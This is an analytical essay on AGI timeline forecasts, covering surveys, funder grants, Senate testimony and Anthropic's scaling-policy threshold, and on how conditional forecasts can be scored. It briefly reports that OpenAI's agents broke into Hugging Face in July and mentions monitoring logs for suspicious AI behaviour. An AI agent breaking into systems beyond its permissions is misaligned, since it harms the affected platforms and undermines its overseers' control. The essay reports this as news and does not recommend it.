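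This test works only for the probability of a fixed event by a fixed date. Median dates can move predictably, because each year without AGI rules out some of the early dates. A forecaster can apply the test by writing down, before each update, which way they expect that probability to move on average. If they expect it to rise or fall, they should adjust it immediately.

### ESPAI's date of 2047

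ESPAI's organisers have ties to the AI safety community, which could benefit from an early date for HLMI. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, replies that money for this work has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please funders. She adds that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents. This is a good answer to the charge that funders bought the result, but people already worried about AI may still have chosen the questions. It is more reassuring that AI Impacts published Adamczewski's reanalysis, which gave a later combined date of 2073. Because the data were open to reanalysis, the forum post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* could use the results to argue against the usual headline.

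The sample is less informative than its size suggests. If the errors of the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question had a correlation of only 0.1, they would count as about ten independent forecasters. Nearly all of them had just seen ChatGPT launch, so the thirteen-year change between 2022 and 2023 may be one shared reaction. The HLMI date moved earlier in both of the later surveys, but two changes are almost no evidence about predictability, especially since the respondents also changed. The 2047 date is decent evidence of what researchers thought in 2023, and shared error is a bigger worry than dishonesty.

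### LEAP's date of 2050

The LEAP team has less of a common interest in the answer. According to Murphy and colleagues, it includes the superforecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that AI will spread slowly through the economy. People with such different expectations would find it hard to steer the result together.

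The experts' and superforecasters' AGI forecasts match closely, but this confirms them less than it seems to, because both groups answered the same complicated question and could have misread it in the same way. Outsiders can read the question's wording, and they found the earlier mistake about scenarios by doing so. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* noted that the institute had corrected both that post and the report.

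The AGI date has no earlier value to compare it with. The Forecasting Research Institute did repeat the Richter scale question, and the larger changes were split fairly evenly between up and down, which gives no reason to suspect slow updating. LEAP does well on interests and inspection, so doubts about its date should focus on the complicated question and on how little anyone knows about 2050.

### The AI Futures Project's date of 2027

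Lifland and colleagues argue in the same post that it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier AI, and an early date helps that case. An arrival in 2027 would also vindicate the title of their best-known work. But throughout 2025 they published later dates, which weakened the case for urgency and brought them mocking headlines. This suggests that they cared about more than the message.

Their median dates moved later three times in a row, then earlier three times in a row. The AI Futures Project subtitled its April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" If each direction were equally likely, six revisions would show at most one change of direction about 19% of the time, so this pattern isn't strong evidence of slow updating.

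The bigger problems are the forecast's independence and how far its evidence can be inspected. The six authors worked from a shared analysis, and their largest source was a METR report whose best evidence is redacted. Readers can examine their model but not that evidence. The authors also published quickly and warned that the model might contain errors. Their forecast is best treated as one informed interpretation of METR's report, and the other November revisions add little to it.

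A similar assessment at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would add more evidence than another dozen forecasters reacting to the first one, and it would add even more if a different evaluator did it. If METR did both and the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the two assessments would be worth only about 1.3 independent ones.

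## Using forecasts to decide what to fund

A grant-maker has to choose between projects this year, before it can know whose forecast was best. Some of those projects may finish too late to be useful. If a foundation pays for doctorates that begin in 2027, the first graduates will start work in the early 2030s, when AI may already be able to do their jobs.

Short timelines favour work that produces results quickly, such as safety tests on current models. They also make technical research more likely to stay relevant, because AI that arrives soon will probably resemble today's. Karnofsky's 2016 *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gave this as a reason for funding such research. It is less clear whether short timelines favour policy work. A law can take years to pass, but a group that has already drafted one can take advantage of a sudden opportunity.

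### A one-year project and a five-year project

Suppose a foundation has $1 million and two ways to spend it. It could fund a team that would take a year to build a tool for monitoring AI agents, or a university that would take five years to train a group of AI safety researchers. The foundation values the tool at 10 units of benefit and the training at 20 if they are ready before AI can do safety research by itself. It assumes either would be worthless if finished later.

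| | Short timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such AI arrives within one year | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that it arrives within five years | 70% | 20% |
| Expected benefit of the tool | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 |
| Expected benefit of the training | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 0.8 × 20 = 16 |

The tool is better than the training only under the short timeline. A foundation that considers the two timelines equally likely can average the benefits, which gives 9.4 for the tool and 11 for the training, so it should fund the training. It should switch to the tool only if it thinks the short timeline is more than about 67% likely. A new forecast that raises that probability from 50% to 60% would not change the grant.

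These numbers also give an upper limit on what a forecast could be worth. If the foundation could find out which timeline was right before choosing, it would get 9 units half the time and 16 the other half, or 12.5 on average. It could spend up to 12% of its budget on finding out, because 88% of 12.5 is 11, the average it would get without knowing. A real forecast is worth much less, since it leaves some doubt about which timeline is right.

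The result depends heavily on the assumption that late projects are worthless. If both projects kept half their value when late, the training would be worth 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10, or 13, under the short timeline, and the tool would be worth 9.5. The training would then be worth more under both timelines, and the foundation could ignore the forecast. It should check that assumption before paying for a better forecast.

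The foundation could also save its money. At 5% interest, a dollar grows to $1.28 in five years. If money is useless once the AI arrives, that dollar has an expected value of 38 cents under the short timeline and $1.02 under the long one. Saving makes sense only if the foundation has a long timeline or expects to find much better projects later.

### How to test for influence

Funders often mention timelines when they explain their grants, and forecasters often say that they have influenced funders. An outsider can check such a claim in three steps:

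1. Find the decision, such as a grant, a new team or a cancelled programme.
2. Find a forecast that the decision-maker cited before or while making it.
3. Ask what the decision-maker would have done otherwise.

Influence is documented if the decision-maker's own statements cover all three. It is plausible if the decision is consistent with the forecast but the funder might have made it anyway. It is merely asserted if nobody has named a decision that outsiders can examine.

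The third step is the hardest. The best evidence is a statement, preferably written in advance, of which forecasts would change the decision. A comparison with similar spending that doesn't depend on AI timelines can also help.

### Open Philanthropy's first big bet

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, made AI risk a major priority. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He wrote that AI would still have been a focus area if he had thought the chance was negligible, but it would have been a lower priority that year. He considered a 20-year timeline urgent for a philanthropist because new fields and organisations grow slowly.

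This case is documented, although the forecast was Karnofsky's own judgement, not the result of a survey or model. The bet at that stage consisted mostly of senior staff time, which he said was scarcer than money.

Open Philanthropy then produced its own timeline research, including Cotra's biological anchors model and Davidson's model of takeoff speeds. This work can't have prompted the original decision, because Cotra's draft came four years later, but it could plausibly have persuaded the organisation to keep funding the area. In 2022, Nick Beckstead of the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's reports to explain his own timeline. The two funders' similar timelines were therefore based partly on the same research.

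### Paying people to change a funder's mind

The Future Fund offered prizes to find out whether its AI timeline was wrong. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20%, defining AGI roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. Anyone whose published analysis moved that probability down to 10% or up to 45% would win $500,000, and moving it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million.

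The fund wrote that finding a serious mistake would change how it allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". A reader in *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* (2022) thought a large enough increase in the estimated risk might lead the fund to support almost nothing but AI. People who have spent millions on a cause may not want to admit a mistake, so a separate jury of superforecasters could award prizes that the fund had refused.

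The prize was unusually well designed because the fund named the thresholds in advance, but the fund didn't say which grants it would make or cancel if someone crossed them. Before the contest closed, FTX filed for bankruptcy. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead warned entrants that they were very unlikely to be paid. The prize's influence on grants has been claimed but not shown.

Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor, the AI Worldviews Contest, with $225,000 in prizes for six essays. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported 135 entries. One of the two first prizes went to Halperin, Mazlish and Chow for their argument from interest rates. The Forecasting Research Institute received a separate $75,000 for its 2022 tournament, which Open Philanthropy called the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

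When a reader asked how much the organisation had changed its mind, Schukraft replied that he wouldn't interpret the winning entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". He added that the judges had been looking for challenges, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were. The contest had no published thresholds and the announcement didn't connect any essay to a grant, so any influence on funding is again only asserted.

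### The surge of 2026

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports much larger sums. The funder committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The first reason it gives is that transformative AI may arrive sooner than many experts had expected. The programme's head had also shortened their timelines because of better models, AI coding agents, AI companies' revenue growth and everyday experience of using AI. But the head thought most of the work would be worth doing even if timelines were long.

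The second reason is that other donors may soon bring much more money. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so a grant now could prepare them to use that money. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* makes a similar case for funding new organisations early, citing an estimate that fortunes made from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to philanthropy. A funder with a long timeline could accept this argument too.

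Coefficient Giving also raised its 2026 budget for global health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, from $175 million to $1 billion, citing expected growth in future funding. The case for these programmes doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. So although shorter timelines are a plausible cause of the surge in AI grants, the funder might have increased those grants a lot anyway.

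Two smaller decisions are better documented. In 2025, Coefficient Giving set up a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams spread their work across different timelines. Such a team would have made little sense without a serious chance of early arrival. Coefficient Giving staff also explain in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that as their timelines shortened, they spent more time looking for people to fill gaps that applicants hadn't filled. They had to close an open call for proposals to do this, though they would have preferred to keep it open as well. Neither account attributes the decision to a single forecast.

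### Who pays for the forecasts

Coefficient Giving also pays for much of the forecasting that it reads. Tereick (2024), in *New Grantmaking Program*, announced forecasting as an official focus area. These are some of the main amounts, including grants from before and after that programme:

| Recipient | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | $6.3 million | Three years, recommended in December 2022 |
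| Forecasting Research Institute | $10.08 million | Three years, awarded in February 2025 |
| All grants from the Forecasting Fund | $15.9 million | 2025 |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | Three years, announced in 2026 |

The second figure comes from Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* grant page, and the 2025 total may include it. Epoch's grant is more than double what the funder had given it over the previous four years. It is also much larger than Epoch's 2024 spending, which Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* puts at $3 million.

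The Forecasting Fund lasted about two years as a separate programme. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced in a notice on its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools that it was winding down the fund. It had planned to spend $8–10 million on those proposals but now expected to support fewer of them. The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving still makes forecasting grants through other programmes, where forecasters have to compete for money with other kinds of AI work.

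### Have forecasting grants changed decisions?

Soon after the closure, Marcus, a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, wrote *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He estimated that donors linked to effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Other donations had freed hens from cages and saved about 200,000 people from malaria, but Marcus could find few decisions that forecasts had clearly improved. He argued that forecasters had started with a tool and then looked for a problem to use it on, with most of the money going to platforms and tools rather than to teams answering important questions.

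The $100 million total is rough. Marcus had listed the Swift Centre as receiving millions, but one of its forecasters said it had not, and Marcus agreed to correct the post. Even if the total is right, it is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. Forecasting could repay its cost by slightly improving a few years of such grants, but someone still needs to show that it has improved them enough to do so.

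In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says the institute has influenced AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American security officials, but most of the details are confidential. The claims may be true, but outsiders can't tell which decisions changed. One reader argued that such influence could be harmful, because superforecasters tend to consider human extinction from AI very unlikely, a view the reader thought was wrong.

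The chief executive's best public example is Open Philanthropy's call for better AI benchmarks. Participants in the 2022 tournament had predicted that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, and that this progress wouldn't settle their disagreements about AI's effects. Open Philanthropy cited the tournament when it launched the call, and the institute was told that the results had played a part. The tournament plausibly influenced the call, but Open Philanthropy might have wanted better benchmarks anyway. According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute forecasting benchmark* grant page, the institute later received $100,000 through a call for benchmarks, apparently the same one.

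The chief executive also argued that forecasting should be compared with think tanks and public data projects, whose effects are similarly hard to trace. That is a fair objection to comparing it with malaria nets, but it doesn't show that forecasting is worth the money, because some think tanks may not be. Epoch's 2024 report counts more than 200 notable mentions in media and reports and includes praise from well-known readers. This doesn't show that the work is worth the money either, because people can cite a graph without changing their plans.

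A staff member at the funder Founders Pledge took a middle position, arguing that paying for extra precision is probably a waste because no important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. They added that writing clear questions and bringing disagreements into the open can improve an organisation's thinking even if nobody uses the final number. This is persuasive, and suggests a funder should ask a forecasting team which decision its forecasts will inform before asking how accurate they are.

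Some forecasters don't expect their work to guide decisions directly. Eli Lifland wrote in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Forecasting is way overrated* that AI Digest's annual survey is meant to show how fast AI is progressing compared with expectations, and to identify accurate forecasters. He called its impact unclear and the decision to repeat it in 2026 "borderline", even though setting it up took him only 18 hours. He was more enthusiastic about work like *AI 2027*, which he values mainly for new ways of thinking about the future.

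### Forecasts and investors

Investors commit far more money to AI than philanthropists do, and company leaders have a reason to offer them exciting forecasts. To show that a forecast influenced an investment, a researcher would need a prospectus, board paper or investor letter that uses it to justify a particular purchase or share sale. A warning about rapid progress in a prospectus's risk section doesn't count, because companies include those to tell investors what could go wrong.

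Statements about current AI aren't evidence that a forecast influenced an investment either. Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing gives the share of its code that Claude writes, but an investor could find that share impressive without believing any forecast about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says that Dario Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2027 informs much of Anthropic's work, but names no investment that depended on it.

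The size of investments in AI can provide indirect evidence of when investors expect AGI. In a 2023 comment under Schukraft's announcement, Ted Sanders defended the prize-winning essay on interest rates against other readers. He imagined a company with a 10% chance of capturing 10% of the gains from AGI. If AGI doubled the world economy for ten years, that chance would be worth about $10 trillion. AI companies' spending and valuations were far below that, so Sanders concluded that even insiders didn't expect AGI soon.

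Companies have since spent much more, but their revenue has also soared. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion. If existing customers would bring in $3 billion a year after running costs, it would pay for itself in less than three and a half years, and the company could justify building it without believing in AGI. If they would bring in only $500 million a year, it would take 20 years, and the chips would be out of date long before then. The company must then expect far more demand, plausibly in part because it forecasts rapid AI progress. But it could instead expect millions of new customers for the AI it already has, so a researcher would need to see its projections to tell which.

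## Using forecasts in government and company safety rules

Officials can quote a forecast without acting on it, so the test for a forecast's influence on grants is also useful for judging its influence on governments. Several governments have heard or repeated AI forecasts since 2025, but there is little evidence that any of those forecasts changed a law. Anthropic's safety policy is unusual because it lets the company's own forecast trigger a rule.

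### Forecasts in front of governments

On 30 September 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing about attacks by AI agents. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, gave AI companies about a 50% chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028. He asked senators to make the companies much more transparent and to redirect computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half their computing power on AI research and development, and gave 10% as an example of a better share.

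That cut would leave AI research with a fifth of its chips. If the amount of labour stayed the same, Cotra's square-root formula implies that companies would find better algorithms at about 45% of their previous speed. The stricter formula, in which labour is a poorer substitute for chips, gives 33%.

The day before the hearing, its chairman, Josh Hawley, announced that he would introduce a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The testimony therefore can't have prompted the hearing's main proposal. Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) reports that the central example was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, told senators that leading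 companies could build fully automated AI researchers within two years. But the senators mostly argued about who should pay for damage and whether restrictions would help China.

Kokotajlo's number was also out of date within six weeks, when his team forecast that superhuman AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027. Hawley's bill wouldn't need rewriting if forecasts changed, because a liability law applies whenever the damage happens.

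Foreign policy experts expect accidents to influence governments more than forecasts will. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 of them about the world in 2035. More than 70% named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change, and only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI.

Politicians hear some forecasts in private, where outsiders can't apply the test. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* listed Cotra among the speakers at a closed briefing planned for 16 September.

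Vice President JD Vance is one of the few senior officials to have said publicly that they read a forecast. In May 2025, weeks after *AI 2027* was published, he told Douthat in *JD Vance on his faith and Trump’s most controversial policies* that he had read it and was worried about the subject. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. He didn't connect the scenario to any decision.

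The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the science that many governments support, treats it as plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate sharply, perhaps because AI speeds up AI research. It gives officials a range to plan for instead of a single year, which is more honest. But because it gives no probabilities, a minister can find support in it for almost any policy. The report makes no policy recommendations, doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments behind it, and doesn't commit them to anything.

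The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closer to linking a forecast with a decision. In a speech on 30 November 2026, which the UK Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point and start improving itself without human direction. He called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control. He also said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, and that he would chair a new Cabinet committee.

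A forecast plausibly influenced those decisions, since a government that expected slow progress would have less reason to hurry. But Burnham gave no probability or date for the tipping point, and a parliamentary committee had already called for an AI bill in September. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a bill. That could leave Britain without its own law for some time, which is hard to reconcile with a tipping point that may be close.

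### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes how the company plans to manage catastrophic risks from its models. It can meet its threshold for automated AI research in two ways:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- It could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. AI's own work must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and a continuing trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

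At double the rate, the company makes as much progress in one year as it normally would in two. Suppose that in a normal year computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold. Anthropic compares its pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with its fastest sustained progress before AI helped much, measured over at least three generations of models.

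Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how Anthropic's position changed in its filings for a share sale. On 2 November, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet it. The next day, it announced that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". The last two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's future pace.

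Cotra had already concluded from METR's assessment, without needing a forecast, that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR had called this plausible for the mid-July models, though it agreed that their catastrophic risk was low. But Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

### What the policy requires next

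Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop developing AI. Under its policy, the company plans to:

- pursue ambitious research into protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems;
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings;
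- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- publish what it finds in its risk reports, with at least one outside reviewer.

Anthropic had already finished one of these tasks. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, its automated system for finding ways around safeguards reached the target on 6 October, almost three months early. The target covered only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and the comparison used the biological ones.

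The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, such as security that could withstand attackers backed by the most powerful states. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these if other companies don't, but it does promise to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has, or will imminently have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. In other situations, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

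The strongest promise depends on forecasts about both Anthropic and its competitors. Clear evidence would be hard to get, because AI companies keep their unreleased models secret from one another. A company that is unsure whether it leads can carry on without breaking the promise.

It is also unclear whether all the duties have started. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. In November, Anthropic announced that its overall progress had met the threshold, but didn't name a model that had. Its next regular risk report is due by February 2027, six months after the last one, and should make this clearer.

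In the November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current. So although the forecast has changed the company's official status, outsiders can't yet name a precaution that Anthropic took because of it.

### Acting on a forecast instead of a measurement

The main advantage of a forecast is that it gives companies more time to prepare. Suppose a company needs four months to confirm that its rate of AI progress has doubled and another six to set up new logs. If it waits for confirmation, the logs will be ready ten months after the acceleration began, and AI will have made twenty months of progress at the old rate. Starting work as soon as the acceleration begins would save four months, or eight months of progress at the old rate. With a forecast made six months ahead, the company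 could have the logs ready when the acceleration begins.

Anthropic has reason to worry about such delays. In its 2 November filing, it admitted that it had not noticed a significant past acceleration until afterwards.

The obvious danger is that outsiders can't check the forecast. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions. Zinner notes that the filing omits the names of the future models, the size of the expected acceleration and the date. Without those details, nobody will be able to score the forecast later.

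The word "expect" is vague too, because the policy doesn't define it as a probability. Suppose precautions cost $100 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if an acceleration came. They would be worth taking once the chance of an acceleration passed 10%, so a company that took "expect" to mean "more likely than not" would act much too late. But if it acted every time the chance reached 10%, about nine in ten alarms would be false, and its staff might stop taking them seriously.

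The company also has a lot of discretion, because it writes the threshold, makes the forecast and decides whether the forecast meets it. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April and July 2026 and acknowledged that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it clarified that AI could make research much faster than it would otherwise be without meeting the threshold, as long as the overall pace stayed constant. That is reasonable, since steady progress is less alarming than accelerating progress. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a clarification like this improves the threshold or just suits the company.

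Adding logs and audits on the basis of a forecast alone is a good policy, because they are a small burden compared with the possible harm and the company can scale them back after a false alarm. A long pause would be a far greater burden, so it is reasonable to ask for measurements as well. In both cases the company should publish the forecast's probability and date, even if it has to keep the evidence secret.

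### Preparing for the shortest plausible timeline

Governments have to choose among other people's forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, which in 2026 ranged from 2027 to 2050 and beyond. One option is to prepare for the earliest plausible date, and Sarma and colleagues set out the case for this in their review for RAND. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and a government isn't ready, the harm could be severe, but if it arrives in 2050, the government will have paid early for experts and testing laboratories that are useful anyway.

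They also give the case against early rules. Badly designed ones can favour big companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers and discourage research that nobody will know was lost. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread out and hard to measure. The argument for early rules also has no natural limit, since a large enough possible catastrophe can justify almost any precaution.

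"Plausible" needs a definition as well. The imaginary forecaster in the first section gave AI a 5% chance of reaching the chosen level by the end of 2027, 10% by 2028 and 25% by 2030. Two officials who accept this forecast could still prepare for different years, one for 2027 and the other for 2030. The choice should depend on what the precaution costs and how much harm it could prevent.

### Choosing measures that help under every timeline

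A government can avoid picking a date by choosing measures that are useful whenever AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues recommend technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international cooperation. IFP, a think tank, has made 23 recommendations for managing automated AI research, including joint guidelines with China.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a related case for reforming institutions and making society more resilient. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think how fast people and organisations change will determine how soon AI affects society, and they don't assume that automated research will end in superintelligence. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. For example, a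 hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is safer whether a cyberattack comes in 2027 or 2040.

This approach lets people with very different timelines support the same policy. The date still matters because making every hospital resilient takes years, and a government has to decide which to protect first. Resilience also works best against harm that society can absorb and recover from, so someone who fears that humans will permanently lose control of AI will want measures that prevent it. The argument still relies on a forecast that human institutions will limit the speed of change. That limit might be weaker than forecast if AI could take over much of the work of adapting.

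People may also disagree about whether a measure helps. IFP recommends ensuring that companies can build data centres in America, but someone who shares Kokotajlo's fear of a race to automate research could think this would make the danger arrive sooner.

### Setting triggers in advance

Another option is to agree now on what to do if AI passes a certain point. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise their assumptions when AI can complete several-week software projects by itself, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

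Companies could supply some of the data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI does, how well people can oversee AI agents, and how companies use their computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. That may be about halfway to the RAND trigger, but "led" may not mean the same as the trigger's "substantially automated". Anthropic's estimate also relied on ratings by its own models.

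A trigger is useless if it leaves too little time to respond. Suppose a government plans to act when the 80% time horizon reaches one working month (167 hours) because it fears what AI could do at one working year (2,000 hours). The horizon must double about 3.6 times to get from one to the other, which gives the government about 14 months if it doubles every four months and almost 20 if it doubles every five and a half. A response that takes 18 months would be ready in time only at the slower rate. The government could draft the law and hire the staff now, so that only a few months of work remain when AI reaches the trigger.

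Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers but warn against making the response automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years, but no single result changed policy much, and people argued about what each one meant. Anthropic once hoped that reaching its own thresholds would be a good time to persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, because one company's precautions can't control the overall risk.

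A trigger is therefore more useful for starting a review by a set deadline than for deciding the response years ahead. Officials can still decide to do nothing, but they have to explain why.

A government can also use different approaches for different policies, as Sarma and colleagues recommend:

| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | When AI shows a dangerous ability, even before its release; plan for the shorter timelines |
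| Research, talent and infrastructure | Continuously, whatever the forecasts say |
| Help for workers | When AI measurably affects jobs and pay, using systems built years earlier |

This is better than applying one timeline to everything, because the consequences of acting too early differ so much between policies. The row on help for workers is the weakest, because if AI replaced many people within a few months, measurements of the effects would come too late, and retraining might not help if there were few new jobs to train for.

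### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, an AI forecast can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues compare it with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular rate. Chip companies came to use that rate as a target, and the forecast was accurate partly because so many people worked to meet it. Gordon Moore, who first made the observation, explained that everyone in the industry believed a company would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the curve.

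A forecast of early superintelligence could be self-fulfilling in the same way, by attracting money and researchers. It could also start a race between the United States and China, since each has a reason to hurry and take fewer precautions if it expects the other to build superintelligence soon. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst argued that "if we pause, we're not going to see China pause". Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that tightly restricts the internet would let AI agents run freely. Even if he is right, American companies might speed up because they believe otherwise.

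A forecast can also turn out wrong because people act on it. Kokotajlo now promotes *AI 2040: Plan A*, his team's plan for slower AI development, which he discussed with Lawfare. If governments adopted the plan because the 2027 forecasts alarmed them, those forecasts could turn out wrong as a result, and a low score would be a poor measure of how useful they had been. But forecasters should get credit for a disaster that doesn't happen only if there is evidence that somebody slowed AI down because of the forecast.

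### Scoring a forecast that assumes no slowdown

Lifland and colleagues' forecast of SAR in 2027 is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. The condition is sensible because it separates what is technically possible from what governments and companies will choose. But if a slowdown happens and the milestone doesn't arrive, nobody can score the forecast, whether the stated probability was 60% or 99%.

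People may not agree whether a slowdown happened. Kokotajlo told senators that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all accepted the need to "pace the frontier" but hadn't meaningfully done it. He suggested looking for a downward bend in the companies' progress towards automating research. That is a good way to check their promises, but it doesn't work well for scoring his forecast, because progress would also bend downwards if the research turned out to be harder than he expected.

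The condition can also make a good forecaster look overconfident. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and governments are more likely to intervene if it is fast:

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deliberate slowdown | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of SAR by the end of 2028 if nobody slows AI down | 90% | 20% |

If nobody could slow AI down, the chance of SAR would be 55%, the average of 90% if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow. But people can score the forecast only if no slowdown happens, which is more likely when progress is slow. The chance of fast progress and no slowdown is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, and the chance of slow progress and no slowdown is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. If no slowdown happens, the chance that progress is fast is therefore only 31% (20 ÷ 65), and the chance of SAR is 0.31 × 90% + 0.69 × 20%, or about 42%. The forecasts of 55% that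 can be scored would come true only about 42% of the time, even though the forecaster had made no mistake about AI.

A forecaster can reduce these problems by publishing the chance of a slowdown along with separate forecasts for what happens with and without one. For example, they might think a slowdown is 40% likely, and give SAR a 70% chance by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. The overall chance of SAR by then is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%, or 50%, which people can score whatever governments do.

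The forecaster should also define a slowdown in advance, by a measure other than the speed of progress. For example, a slowdown could mean that the two leading companies each use less than a quarter of their computing power on AI research for six months. Progress that stalled for technical reasons would then count against the forecast.
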